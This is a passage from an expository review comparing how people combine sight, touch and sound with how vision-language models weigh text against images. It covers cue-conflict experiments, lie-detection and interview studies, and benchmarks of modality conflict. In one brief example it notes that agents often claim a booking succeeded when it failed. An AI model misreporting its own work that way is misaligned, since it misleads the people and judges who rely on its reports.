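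If people weight each sense by its reliability, these thresholds determine how much each sense should count and how precise the combined estimate should be. The predictions below use the rounded thresholds. The middle row is for an image exactly as reliable as touch.

| Image | Threshold by sight | Threshold by touch | Predicted weight on sight | Predicted threshold with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
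| No noise | 4% | 8.5% | 82% | 3.6% |
| As reliable as touch | 8.5% | 8.5% | 50% | 6.0% |
| Most noise | 20% | 8.5% | 15% | 7.8% |

Ernst and Banks tested the weights by making sight and touch disagree slightly. On some trials one ridge looked 58 mm tall but felt 52 mm tall, or the reverse. The observer compared it with a ridge whose seen and felt heights agreed, and the height at which the two seemed equal was taken as the observer's estimate, somewhere between 52 and 58 mm. By the weights in the table, a ridge that looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall should seem about 57 mm tall with a clean image and 53 mm with the noisiest one. The measured weights were close to the predictions and shifted gradually from sight to touch as the noise increased.

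The weights alone do not prove that people blend the two senses, because someone who relied on sight in half the trials and touch in the other half would also show an average weight of 50%. Blending should make the estimates more precise, which switching between senses would not do. The thresholds with both senses were close to the predicted values, which supports blending. The best evidence comes from the middle noise levels, where the predicted threshold is up to 29% lower than that of either sense alone. At the two extremes, the predicted gain over the better sense is less than 10%, so it would be hard to tell whether a person combined the senses or used only the better one.

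The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so observers could not learn over many trials that the image had become unreliable. They had to adjust the weights they gave to sight and touch within the one second they saw and felt each ridge.

This account explains visual capture without a special rule for vision. A clear view of an object is usually much more precise than the feel of it, so vision gets nearly all the weight. Touch should dominate when the view is poor, and Ernst and Banks saw behaviour close to that with their noisiest images. The evidence comes from a small group, since Ernst and Banks thank four people for taking part as observers. The seen and felt heights never differed by more than 11%, and they expected that people might disregard one sense if the conflict were larger.

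David Alais and David Burr (2004) found a similar pattern for sight and sound. *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation* describes their task, in which people judged which of two successive events was further left. Each event was a sight, a sound or both. Vision dominated the perceived location when the visual cue was sharp, but sound dominated when Alais and Burr blurred the cue heavily.

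Later studies have tested how closely people follow the ideal weights, and the results vary by task. Allen and Goldreich (2026), in *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, had people judge the size of a disk held edge-on between thumb and index finger. The distance between the fingers and the way the disk's curved edge presses into the skin are both cues to its size. Optimal weighting described the judgments better than using only the more reliable cue or taking a plain average. Kirsch and Kunde (2019), in *Multisensory integration in virtual interactions with distant objects*, studied people who enclosed objects on a screen with cursors they moved by hand. The results went in the direction optimal weighting predicts, but the size of the biases and the variability of the judgments both differed from the predictions.

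Some of the errors are systematic. Battaglia and colleagues (2003) found that people who located events by sight and sound gave vision more weight than its reliability justified. Another study of how people locate sights and sounds, which describes Alais and Burr's task, also found that they gave vision too much weight. Barua and colleagues note that researchers kept the Bayesian framework after Battaglia's result and added parameters for the bias towards vision and for differences between individual listeners. People can therefore favour vision because the visual information is good, or because they habitually trust vision more than its quality justifies. An experiment has to vary or measure reliability to separate these two causes.

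### When people stop combining sight and sound

In these experiments, the two cues nearly always concerned the same object. Körding and colleagues tested what happens when people can't be sure of that. Participants saw a brief flash and heard a brief burst of noise, each from one of five positions spaced 5 degrees apart, and reported where each had been. The experimenters chose the two positions independently, so they matched in only 5 of the 25 possible pairings. The analysis covered 19 people and excluded a twentieth who could hardly locate the sounds.

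The flash pulled the perceived position of the noise towards it, but the pull weakened as the distance between them grew. It was also much weaker than it would be if people always combined the two senses. The participants' visual estimates had a standard deviation of about 2 degrees and their auditory estimates about 9 degrees, so always combining them would give vision about 95% of the weight, and the noise would seem to come from almost the same place as the flash.

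The causal-inference model, which estimates how likely the two cues are to have a common cause, explained 97% of the variation in the responses with four fitted parameters. A model that always combined the cues explained 56%. A model that never combined them fell between the two, much closer to the causal-inference model. The fitted prior probability of a common cause was 0.28, not far from the actual proportion of pairings in which the positions matched, 0.20.

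People shift gradually from combining the cues to separating them. According to the 2026 review *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, they often combine the cues partially at intermediate distances, and monkeys and other primates also show evidence of causal inference.

Körding and colleagues also applied their model to an earlier experiment in which people pointed to a sound and said whether it shared a cause with a light. People pointed close to the light when they reported one cause, but slightly too far from it when they reported two. The model reproduces this without assuming that the light repels the sound. Suppose the sound is straight ahead and the light is 5 degrees to the right. When noise in the person's hearing shifts the sound's perceived location to the right, the sound seems close to the light, and the person reports one cause. The remaining trials are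 mostly ones where the noise shifted it to the left, so the average answer on them is too far left.

An ideal observer would therefore also refuse to combine distant cues, so doing so is not a failure of reasoning. Körding's participants behaved much more like an observer who first decides whether to combine cues than like one who always combines them. Battaglia's result is better evidence that people fall short of the ideal, because it concerns how much they trust vision.

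### Detecting lies by sight, sound and transcript

Judging whether a stranger is lying also involves several channels, but people are much worse at it. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 reports, in which 24,483 people judged statements by 4,435 speakers. In a typical experiment, half the statements were lies, and the judges had no training or lie-detecting equipment and did not know the speaker. They were right about 54% of the time. They correctly classified 61% of truthful statements but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

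The averages for each medium were:

| Medium | Correct judgments | Statements judged truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Silent video | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Sound only | 53.0% | 58.8% |
| Video with sound | 54.0% | 56.3% |

These figures come from different experiments, which could differ in ways other than the medium. Bond and DePaulo therefore also looked at 50 studies in which the researchers varied the medium. They expressed the differences in standard deviations. By the standards of social psychology, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.4 a medium one.

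Silent video was worse than sound alone by 0.37, worse than video with sound by 0.44, and worse than a written transcript by 0.28, although the transcript comparison is based on only ten experimental results. Transcripts, sound alone and video with sound did not differ significantly from one another.

The most useful comparison for judging the value of an added channel is between sound alone and sound with a picture. Across 47 results, the difference was 0.06 in favour of including the picture, with a 95% confidence interval from almost exactly zero to 0.11. The picture was close to useless as evidence, but on average it did not make people worse at catching lies. This counts against the idea that people catch lies better if they look away.

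It also suggests that people gave the picture less weight than the sound. With the table's percentages converted to d′, the equal-weights formula predicts that adding the picture would reduce accuracy from 53.0% to about 52.5%, but the average for video with sound was 54.0%. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments, and the differences are small.

The picture did affect how ready people were to believe a speaker. In silent video, judges classified 54% of statements as truthful when the speakers had no special reason to want to be believed, and 47% when they did. Motivation had no effect on how truthful speakers *sounded*. Bond and DePaulo attribute this to a largely visual stereotype of a liar as tense and tormented, which an honest speaker who is anxious to be believed may fit. Differences in readiness to believe also explain much of the variation between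 studies. In studies where judges caught more lies, they generally also mistook more truths for lies, and the correlation between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths was −0.53.

Low accuracy in detecting lies could mean that people rely on the wrong signs or that there are few good signs to rely on. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, compared the behaviour that makes people suspect a lie with the behaviour that actually accompanies lying. They found substantial overlap and concluded that the main problem is that the signs are weak. If so, removing a misleading channel would not help people detect lies much, because the remaining signs are weak too.

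### Interviews that make predictions worse

An experiment in *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) is better evidence that an added channel can do harm, because its participants already had good information. Each participant predicted the semester grades of two fellow students. They received background facts about both students, including past grades, which are a valid predictor, and interviewed one of the two, asking whatever questions they liked.

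In one condition, the interviewee used a random system to decide how to answer, so the interview contained no real information. Participants formed impressions from these random answers as confidently as from real ones. The study's term for this is *sensemaking*, the ability to fit almost anything an interviewee says into a coherent picture.

The interviews made the predictions less accurate. Dana and colleagues attribute the loss to *dilution*, in which information with no predictive value weakens the influence of information that has some. If a person gave a worthless impression as much weight as past grades, the equal-weights formula implies that their predictions would correlate with actual grades only 71% as strongly as past grades alone would.

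The loss could have had other causes, such as the effort of conducting a conversation, so in a second study participants watched a random interview instead of conducting one. This did little to reduce their tendency to read meaning into it. In a third study, people believed so strongly in interviews that they preferred a random one to none at all. So a person's confidence in a channel can be a poor guide to its value, and asking people which information they found helpful would not have revealed the problem.

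The random interview is the human equivalent of replacing a channel with one from an unrelated run. It shows that people can reach confident conclusions from a source that contains no information, which comparing a real interview with no interview could not show.

### Judging musicians by sight or sound

Chia-Jung Tsay (2013) reported that people were better at guessing the winners of classical music competitions without sound, the channel they considered most important. Participants saw or heard six-second clips of the top three finalists and guessed who had won. *When eyes outvote ears* (Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez, 2026) reviews Tsay's experiments and the later attempts to repeat them.

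Tsay first offered people a cash bonus for guessing the winner and let them choose which kind of clip to judge from. Most (58.5%) chose sound alone. But in an experiment with 185 people who knew little about classical music, those who watched silent video picked the winner 46.4% of the time, and those given both video and sound did so 35.4% of the time. Those who only heard the music picked the winner 28.8% of the time, below the 33.3% expected by chance. Professional musicians showed the same pattern. In another experiment, Tsay reduced the video to moving outlines, and people picked the winner 48.8% of the time.

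In *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018) repeated Tsay's experiment with 375 people and nine of the original ten sets of clips. Silent video again had an advantage, but a smaller one. A second experiment used different clips and asked people to choose between a winner and a runner-up. A third paired winners with musicians eliminated in earlier rounds, so that the difference in quality would be easier to hear. The table compares these results with Tsay's and with those of a new experiment by Vogt and colleagues.

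| Experiment | People | Guessing | Silent video | Sound only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsay (2013), novices | 185 | 33.3% | 46.4% | 28.8% | 35.4% |
| Tsay (2013), professional musicians | 103 | 33.3% | 47.0% | 25.7% | 29.5% |
| Mehr and colleagues, Tsay's clips | 375 | 33.3% | 38.7% | 29.7% | 36.4% |
| Mehr and colleagues, winner against runner-up | 300 | 50% | 51.1% | 44.6% | 42.6% |
| Mehr and colleagues, winner against early loser | 150 | 50% | 45.2% | 68.4% | 63.6% |
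| Vogt and colleagues, violinists | 104 | 33.3% | 50.5% | 35.1% | 38.0% |

In the third experiment by Mehr and colleagues, people who could hear the music did far better than those who could only see it. Mehr and colleagues concluded that sight does not generally beat sound, and that Tsay's result depends on the clips. Those clips also differed in camera angle, the number of people in view and other features unrelated to the playing.

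Vogt and colleagues addressed this criticism by using footage of semi-finalists playing the same passage, with similar camera work. Participants still did best with silent video. However, the study used only four sets of performers, so the result depends on four winners, however many people took part.

Other replications are divided. In Wilbiks and Yi's *Musical Novices Are Unable to Judge Musical Quality from Brief Video Clips* (2022), 96 people watched the silent ensemble clips from Tsay's 2014 follow-up study and picked the winner 35.0% of the time, close to chance. *Sight-over-sound effect depends on interaction…* (Samma, Honda and Fujii, 2025) tested 301 people on Japanese brass bands. They answered correctly 40.9% of the time with silent video, better than chance, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the three kinds of clip. Brass band players were at chance with all three.

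Chiba and colleagues (2023) proposed that sight helps people judge performers who are close in quality, and sound helps when they are far apart. Their experiment with 155 people partly supported this. People judged closely matched pianists better from silent video, and unequal players of the Tsugaru shamisen, a Japanese string instrument, better from sound. The other two comparisons did not match the prediction. Tsay's 2014 study is also hard to reconcile with the proposal. People in that study correctly distinguished a top-ten orchestra from a regional or university one 64.3% of the time from silent video, but only 53.0% from sound.

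Most of this debate is about whether sight beats sound. The evidence that adding sound to a silent video makes people less accurate is weaker than the headline suggests. Accuracy fell significantly in Tsay's experiments and in that of Vogt and colleagues, but in the direct replication by Mehr and colleagues it fell by only 2.3 points, about the standard error of that difference. In Mehr and colleagues' third experiment, adding the picture to the sound lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, again too little to rule out chance with 50 people in each group.

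People who judged from sound scored 28.8%, below the one-third they would have got by guessing, which means that the sound in those particular clips was misleading about the winner. This harm is different from the dilution in the interview study, and could disappear with another set of clips.

Finally, an answer in these experiments counts as correct if it agrees with the competition's jury. The jurors saw the performers as well as hearing them, and a performer's movements may have swayed them too. Silent video could then predict the verdict without revealing who played best. A similar problem can arise in any evaluation that treats human reviewers' verdicts as the truth, if the same channel biases both the reviewers and the AI judge.

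### Why the results differ, and what they suggest about AI

People combine sight and touch well partly because they can tell from the signal itself how reliable it is. Ernst and Banks suggest a way for the brain to do this without calculating a variance. In their proposal, each neuron responds most strongly to a particular height. A clear image produces a narrow peak of activity around one height, while a noisy image produces a broad one. If the brain multiplies the pattern of activity from sight by the pattern from touch, the peak of the product lies closer to the narrower of the two peaks, so the more reliable sense gets more weight.

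An impression from an interview has no such built-in sign of quality. Dana's participants were as confident after hearing random answers as after hearing real ones, so they had no reason to discount the random ones.

Experience probably matters too. A person who misjudges the height of a cup finds out when they reach for it, and adults have had years of such practice. An interviewer rarely learns how a rejected candidate would have performed, and people who believe a lie may never discover it. Bond and DePaulo note that the psychologist Paul Ekman lists inadequate feedback among the reasons people fail to detect lies. Körding's participants combined cues well without being told whether their answers were right, so the practice need not take place in the laboratory.

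None of these experiments varied feedback while keeping the task the same, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. It also cannot explain every result. If Hartwig and Bond are right, the signs of lying are too weak for better feedback to help much. Weak signs are a harder explanation to apply to the interview study, because its participants had a good predictor in front of them and still did worse after an interview.

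The experiments are not evidence about any AI model. A vision-language model did not learn to combine images and text by reaching for objects, and its training may not have taught it how far to trust a screenshot or an agent's account of its own work. It might adjust well to a blurred image and badly to a fluent but empty explanation, or the reverse.

The human research does offer hypotheses and ways to test them. Visual capture looked like a fixed preference until researchers varied the quality of the image, so an AI model that seems to favor text may simply have received clearer text. Barua and colleagues adopted the cue-conflict method to examine that possibility. Based on the interview study, researchers could also test whether a model that already has good evidence does worse when given an extra channel that seems plausible but contains no information. The advantage of silent video depended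 on the choice of clips, so a test of an AI judge needs many different tasks as well as many runs.

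## Experiments on how AI models weigh text against images

Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether vision-language models, which take both text and images as input, tend to follow the text or the image when the two disagree. Counting how often a model follows the text cannot settle this, because the model may be biased towards text or the text may be clearer than the image. Researchers have made progress by varying the quality of each source, as they did with visual capture in people.

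### Reports of text dominance and visual dominance

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked ten models questions about photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures and web pages. Each question came with an image and a passage of text, and in one condition the passage supported a wrong answer. The prompt warned that the text might contain errors. For questions that a model answered differently from the image alone and from the text alone, the researchers calculated how often its answer from both together matched the text-only answer rather than the image-only one. The table gives this share for five of the models when the passage was wrong.

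| Model | Photographs | Documents | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 86% | 88% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku | 83% | 48% | 77% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29% | 37% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 18% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10% | 3% | 29% |

Deng and colleagues called the pattern "blind faith in text". The phrase fits LLaVA, but Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o mostly followed the image. These two models followed the text most often in mathematics, where they were worst at answering from the image. Both got less than 60% of the mathematical questions right from the image alone, compared with at least 85% of the document questions. A model that can't read a figure has some reason to rely on the passage. Deng and colleagues also found that models tended to follow whichever source made them more certain of their answer when they were given that source alone.

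One of their results does point to a bias. The model Phi-3.5 followed the text more often when the text came before the image in the prompt. The order doesn't change the evidence in either one, so the strength of the evidence can't explain the difference.

In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite preference in eight of ten models that also accept audio. They combined a sentence, a picture and a sound that each represented something different, such as an animal, a vehicle and a musical instrument, and asked the models what the example was mainly about. The eight models chose the picture more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, chose the picture in 72% of cases and the text in 7%. The other two models, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, each chose the text 52% of the time.

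When given only a sentence and a picture, however, all ten models chose the picture more often, including the two that had leaned towards text. If those two had a fixed preference for text over images, removing the sound would not have reversed it. The question has no correct answer, and a model could reasonably treat a picture as the main content and a short sentence as its caption. Since Yan and colleagues did not measure how strongly each source supported its answer, their percentages are ambiguous in the same way as those of Deng and colleagues.

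### Relative uncertainty

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, varied the difficulty of the image and the text separately. They asked six models from the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families about the colours of simple shapes. To make an image harder, they shrank the shape, partly covered it or surrounded it with others. To make a text harder, they replaced a plain statement that a square was blue with one that it was the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings.

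They measured a model's uncertainty by the entropy of its answer, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one answer and rises as the probability spreads out. With *H*ₜ for the entropy given only the text and *H*ᵥ for the entropy given only the image, the relative uncertainty is

ΔH = 2(Hₜ − Hᵥ) / (Hₜ + Hᵥ)

A negative value means the model is more certain about the text. For example, if the entropy is 0.2 for the text and 0.6 for the image, ΔH is −1.

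In all six models, the probability of following the text fell steadily as ΔH rose. The models differed in their *balance point*, the value of ΔH at which they followed each source half the time. It was below zero for the Qwen models, so the text had to be clearly easier than the image for them to follow it half the time. It was near zero or above for the LLaVA models.

A model's balance point can contradict a simple count of how often it follows the image. Qwen2.5-VL had a lower balance point than its predecessor, Qwen2-VL, and kept following the image even when the text was much easier for it, which suggests a stronger preference for images. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often, but it was also relatively more certain about the images in this test.

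These curves show when a model's answer switches from matching one source to matching the other, but not how the model reaches that answer. They could come from a model that uses only one source for each answer or from one that combines both.

### Predicting the joint answer from each source alone

Barua and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities. They collected 2,765 questions, each with a passage and an image that supported different answers. Of these, 1,000 were about scanned documents, 1,000 about photographs and 765 about real-world scenes such as traffic. Many of the passages came from Deng and colleagues. Barua's team made five increasingly blurred versions of each image and replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the words in each passage with random ones. Including the clean versions, this gave 36 combinations of image and passage for each question.

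The experiments tested four small open-weight models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash. The models' preference between text and image shifted gradually with the quality of each source. On documents, the mildest blur was enough to switch Qwen3.5-4B from the image's answer to the text's, probably because even slight blur makes small print illegible.

To predict these shifts, Barua and colleagues measured each model's log-odds between the two answers in four situations: with the question alone, with the passage, with the image, and with both. Positive log-odds favour the text's answer. The log-odds from the question alone are the prior, π₀. Subtracting the prior from the log-odds with the passage gives the text evidence, *e*ₜ, and doing the same for the image gives the image evidence, *e*ᵥ. Their weighted sum then predicts the log-odds with both sources:

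s = π₀ + βₜeₜ + βᵥeᵥ

The weights βₜ and βᵥ are the only fitted numbers, and they are the same for every question in a dataset.

For Qwen3.5 on real-world scenes with clean inputs, the average prior was −0.10. The passage moved the log-odds by 4.77 towards the text's answer, and the image moved them by 1.65 towards its own. The fitted weights were 0.477 for the text and 0.707 for the image, so the predicted log-odds are −0.10 + 0.477 × 4.77 − 0.707 × 1.65 = 1.00, or a 73% probability of the text's answer. A calibrated observer, with both weights at 1, would give it a 95% probability.

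Barua and colleagues compared this rule with several others. They fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was degraded, then tested them on new questions where both sources were degraded. The table gives R², the share of the variation in joint preferences that each rule explained, averaged over the three datasets.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
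| Follow the more confident source | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add the evidence, both weights 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Add the evidence, fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Fitted weights plus an interaction | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Fitted weights, free prior weight and constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The fitted weights clearly improved the predictions. The interaction term added almost nothing, though it would have helped if, for instance, a model gave the passage less weight when the image was clear. In a separate comparison, a random forest, a flexible statistical method that can detect many kinds of interaction, beat the simple rule by at most 0.015.

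The evidence that the models blend their sources is weaker than the table suggests. The rule of following the more confident source has no fitted parameters, so the fair comparison is with the blending rule that fixes both weights at 1. That blending rule also did better in all four models, but in three of them by only about 0.03. Barua and colleagues did not test a switching rule with a fitted bias, such as one that picks the image unless the text is much more certain.

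The weights from the first experiment also predicted preferences almost as well as newly fitted ones when the inputs were damaged in other ways. In a second experiment, Barua and colleagues blacked out parts of the image instead of blurring it, and rewrote the passages to be less and less informative while staying fluent. In one example, a brand name clearly visible on a pair of skis became faint lettering, then a vague reference to a French brand. The original weights' R² was no more than 0.021 lower than that of the new weights in any model. This makes it more likely that the weights describe something stable about each model and dataset rather than the model's response to blur.

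### How a model can favour images and still follow the text

The rule separates weight from evidence, so it can explain why a model takes one side. The ratio βₜ/βᵥ measures integration bias, and a value below 1 means the model gives images more weight. The ratio of the average text evidence to the average image evidence shows which source is stronger. Multiplying the two ratios gives the pull of the text relative to the image. The table shows each calculation for clean inputs, with the weight ratio first.

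| Model | Documents | Photographs | Real-world scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.661 × 1.44 = 0.95 | 0.563 × 2.03 = 1.14 | 0.675 × 2.88 = 1.94 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.650 × 1.86 = 1.21 | 0.620 × 2.83 = 1.75 | 0.558 × 3.07 = 1.71 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.964 × 1.58 = 1.52 | 1.044 × 1.41 = 1.47 | 1.267 × 3.77 = 4.78 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.063 × 1.36 = 1.45 | 1.449 × 1.40 = 2.03 | 1.436 × 2.66 = 3.82 |

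Qwen3.5 gave images more weight than text on all three datasets. On documents, the text evidence was stronger, but the extra weight gave images slightly more influence on the answer. On real-world scenes, the text evidence was almost three times as strong as the image evidence, so text had nearly twice as much influence despite the model's bias towards images. Someone who only counted answers would conclude that Qwen3.5 prefers images in documents and text in real-world scenes, although its weight ratio was nearly the same for both.

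Text evidence was stronger in all twelve cases. The passages state their answer outright, while the model has to find the answer in the image. In the experimenters' checks, models given only the passage favoured its intended answer 92 to 96% of the time, compared with 69 to 91% for models given only the image.

**Much of the "blind faith in text" may therefore come from passages that are easier to read than the images.** A real bias can add to this, as it did in Qwen2.5-VL-3B on photographs and scenes, but it disappeared in the 7-billion-parameter version, where weight ratios were between 0.97 and 1.03. Gemma3-12B gave images more weight on every dataset, unlike its smaller version. The visual preference that Yan and colleagues reported is compatible with the same rule, since a clear picture could supply stronger evidence than a four-word sentence, but nobody has measured the two kinds of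 evidence on those examples.

Zhang and colleagues' result also fits, because as a text becomes harder, it provides weaker evidence and has less influence, even if the weights stay the same. Their balance point serves a similar purpose to the weight ratio, but the two are not interchangeable, because entropy measures a model's uncertainty over all possible answers, while log-odds compare only two.

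### What the weights do not measure

The experiment by Barua and colleagues measures how a model weighs two sources against each other. Neither source's answer counts as correct, so a model with a weight ratio of 1 is not necessarily more accurate than one with a ratio of 0.6.

The evidence terms also come from the model's own responses, so a mistake in how the model reads text would not show up in the weights. Suppose a judge reads an agent's statement "I have selected 30 March" and becomes almost certain that the booking succeeded, although agents often write this when they have failed. Under the rule, the statement would count as strong text evidence. There could be no measured integration bias, because the judge gives the statement just as much weight when it also has a screenshot.

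The experiment also did not include sources with a shared origin, such as an agent's reasoning and its final message. Adding up the evidence from such sources can count one mistake twice.

The experiments were also limited to small models, with about 3 to 12 billion parameters, choosing between two supplied answers. When the four main models reasoned first and then picked from a multiple-choice list, their choices matched the measured preference in 75 to 82% of the cases where the order of the options did not affect the choice. Agreement was 82 to 94% when the measured preference was strong.

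### Estimates that can be right or wrong

BayesBench, a benchmark by Ma and colleagues, uses tasks with correct answers. Models estimate the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths and the straight-line distance between the ends of a path through a maze. Each of these three tasks comes as text, as an image or as both, and the text and image agree. The text versions of the line tasks show the lines as keyboard characters. A fourth task, estimating the length of a conversation from its transcript, uses only text.

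The experimenters measured nine models' errors with each source alone and calculated how well an ideal weighted average of the two estimates would do. One version weights each source by how variable the model's estimates from it are. A stricter version uses the true answers to correct each source's systematic errors and to account for errors the two share.

Having both text and images did not always help. Llama 4 Maverick was the only model that performed better with both than with either alone on all three tasks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did so on two. Llama 4 Maverick also beat the reliability-weighted average. A random forest predicted the model's answers to both sources together from its answers to each alone, and did so better than any weighted average, so the model was probably not just averaging two finished estimates. It might, for example, have used one source to help interpret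 the other.

GPT-5 Mini was among the most accurate models overall but combined text and images poorly. On the maze task, its error was 0.01 with text alone and 0.2 with the image alone, on a scale where always guessing the middle of the range scores 1. The image still influenced its answers when it had both. If the errors are independent and unbiased, the best weight on the image is 0.01² / (0.01² + 0.2²), or about 0.25%, and any weight above 0.5% makes the estimate worse than text alone. For example, a weight of 5% would raise the error from 0.01 to about 0.014.

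This failure is small in absolute terms and arose in an unusual situation. Ma and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in the other models where they could, but GPT-5 Mini allowed only a minimum setting. The remaining reasoning probably explains the model's near-perfect score on the written maze descriptions. Still, many judges will face the same imbalance when one channel is almost enough to answer the question and another is vague.

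Ma and colleagues also tested whether models adapt in the right direction. They changed each task in five ways, such as blurring the image or showing more of the previous trials. Each change should lead a Bayesian observer to rely more on its prior expectations. A model gained a point for each shift in the right direction and lost one for each in the wrong direction, so the score for a task runs from −5 to 5. The scores are averages over repeated resampling of the data.

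| Model | Line ratio | Marker position | Maze distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| Phi 4 Multimodal | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | −2.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 1.6 |
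| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.7 | −1.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

GPT-5 Mini has the highest total even though it combined text and images inefficiently. The score records only the direction of a change, not its size, and it covers how a model balances new input against prior expectations, not text against images. A model could pass such a test by relying less on a screenshot when it is blurred, even if it still relied on it far too much.

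### Adjustment in the right direction but not by enough

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an experiment that measured the size of the adjustment in six open-weight models. The models estimated where a marker lay on a ruled line. An image showed the marker as a blob, blurred to varying degrees, and a sentence gave either an exact position or a range. The image and the sentence disagreed slightly, as in the experiment by Ernst and Banks. The experimenters used each model's errors with the image and the width of the stated range to calculate the ideal weight on the image.

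All six models gave the image more weight when the ideal weight was higher, but none adjusted fully. A slope of 1 would mean the weight rose as much as it should. The slope was 0.82 for Qwen3-VL-32B and 0.69 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The other four models had slopes between 0.11 and 0.43, and the two that read the ruler worst had the lowest slopes.

Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence, so the models often copied the text and ignored the image. An average weight of 0.3 on the image could therefore mean that a model relied on the text in most trials and the image in the rest. Ernst and Banks ruled out this kind of switching in people by showing that having both senses made judgments more precise. The copied answers suggest that switching at least partly explains these models' weights. This is a reason for caution about the blending that Barua and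 colleagues inferred from different models and a different task.

The models also weighted the inputs poorly in extreme cases. When the experimenters removed the ruler from the image, five of the models gave the image a weight of 0.00 to 0.07, where the ideal was 0.02 to 0.20. With a perfectly clear image and an exact sentence, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the image a weight of 0.70.

### Where integration bias could come from

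Deng and colleagues suggest that models favour text because developers build them on language models trained on far more text than images. They show mathematically that such an imbalance can lead to larger errors on combined inputs, but they do not establish that it causes the preference for text.

A model may also learn to ignore an input that added nothing during training. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports tests of OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. The experimenters replaced the instruction with one for a different task in the same scene. When the instruction had been the only guide to the task, the robot carried out the new instruction 97% of the time. When each task had its own arrangement of objects, so that the image already identified the task, the robot carried out the new instruction at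 most 1% of the time. For another robot model, π0.5, the rates were 97% and 28%.

Experimenters tried to produce this neglect deliberately by painting a coloured square that identified the task onto every training image, which made the instruction redundant. But the robot still followed a conflicting instruction 92% of the time after this training, compared with 93% for a version trained without the squares. Redundancy may therefore matter less than which source a model has already learned to use. Either way, the weight a model gives a channel could reflect its training more than the channel's reliability in a given case.

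### Evidence from frontier models

*ChemArgus* (2026) tests larger commercial models on chemistry problems whose figures appear either as images or as descriptions written by the benchmark's creators. On complete problems, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 scored 6.5 to 7.7 percentage points lower with the images, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 2.0 points higher. Because the two versions never conflict, the comparison measures how well models extract evidence, not how they weigh it. The results do suggest that text can still be the stronger source for some recent models. The advantage also depends on the task, since Claude Opus 5 scored 3.2 points higher with images when it had to solve only a single step.

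*C³PO* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between video, audio, images and text, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored far below people. Smaller open models often failed badly when the modalities openly conflicted.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *SIGNPOST-Bench*, the largest test of conflict between text and images that has correct answers. They asked 20 models where photographs had been taken, and used an image editor to change the signs in 5,111 scenes. One version removed the selected text, another replaced it with text that suited the true location, and another named a place on a different continent. An exact answer scores 100, and the score halves with every 138 km of error.

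| Model | Original text | Text removed | Compatible text | Conflicting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.0 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 44.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1 | 40.9 | 47.7 | 34.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.3 | 32.0 | 39.5 | 25.9 |

All 20 models did better with the original text than without it, and all did worse with conflicting text. When the false place could be found on a map, 6.5% to 20.1% of guesses landed within 50 km of it, depending on the model. Unrelated words in another script also increased the error, so some of the harm came from confusion rather than from following a false sign. The results may not apply to a judge that receives text as a separate channel, because the text in this test is part of the image and the models had to answer without reasoning first.

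Following signs can be reasonable for a model, since most real signs are accurate. By the scores in the table, compatible text helped each model slightly more than conflicting text hurt it, so following signs would improve scores if about half of them were genuine. But across all 20 models, compatible text reduced the average error by 379 km and conflicting text raised it by 1,577 km, so about four in five signs would have to be genuine for following them to reduce the average error. The two measures differ because the score barely changes once a guess is more than 1,000 km off, while the average error keeps rising with distance.

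## Tasks on which AI models do worse with an added modality

To find out whether an extra source makes a model's answers worse, researchers need to run ablations on questions that have correct answers. In such tests, models have sometimes lost accuracy even when the added material was true and relevant. Images helped the same models a great deal on other tasks.

### Four possible causes

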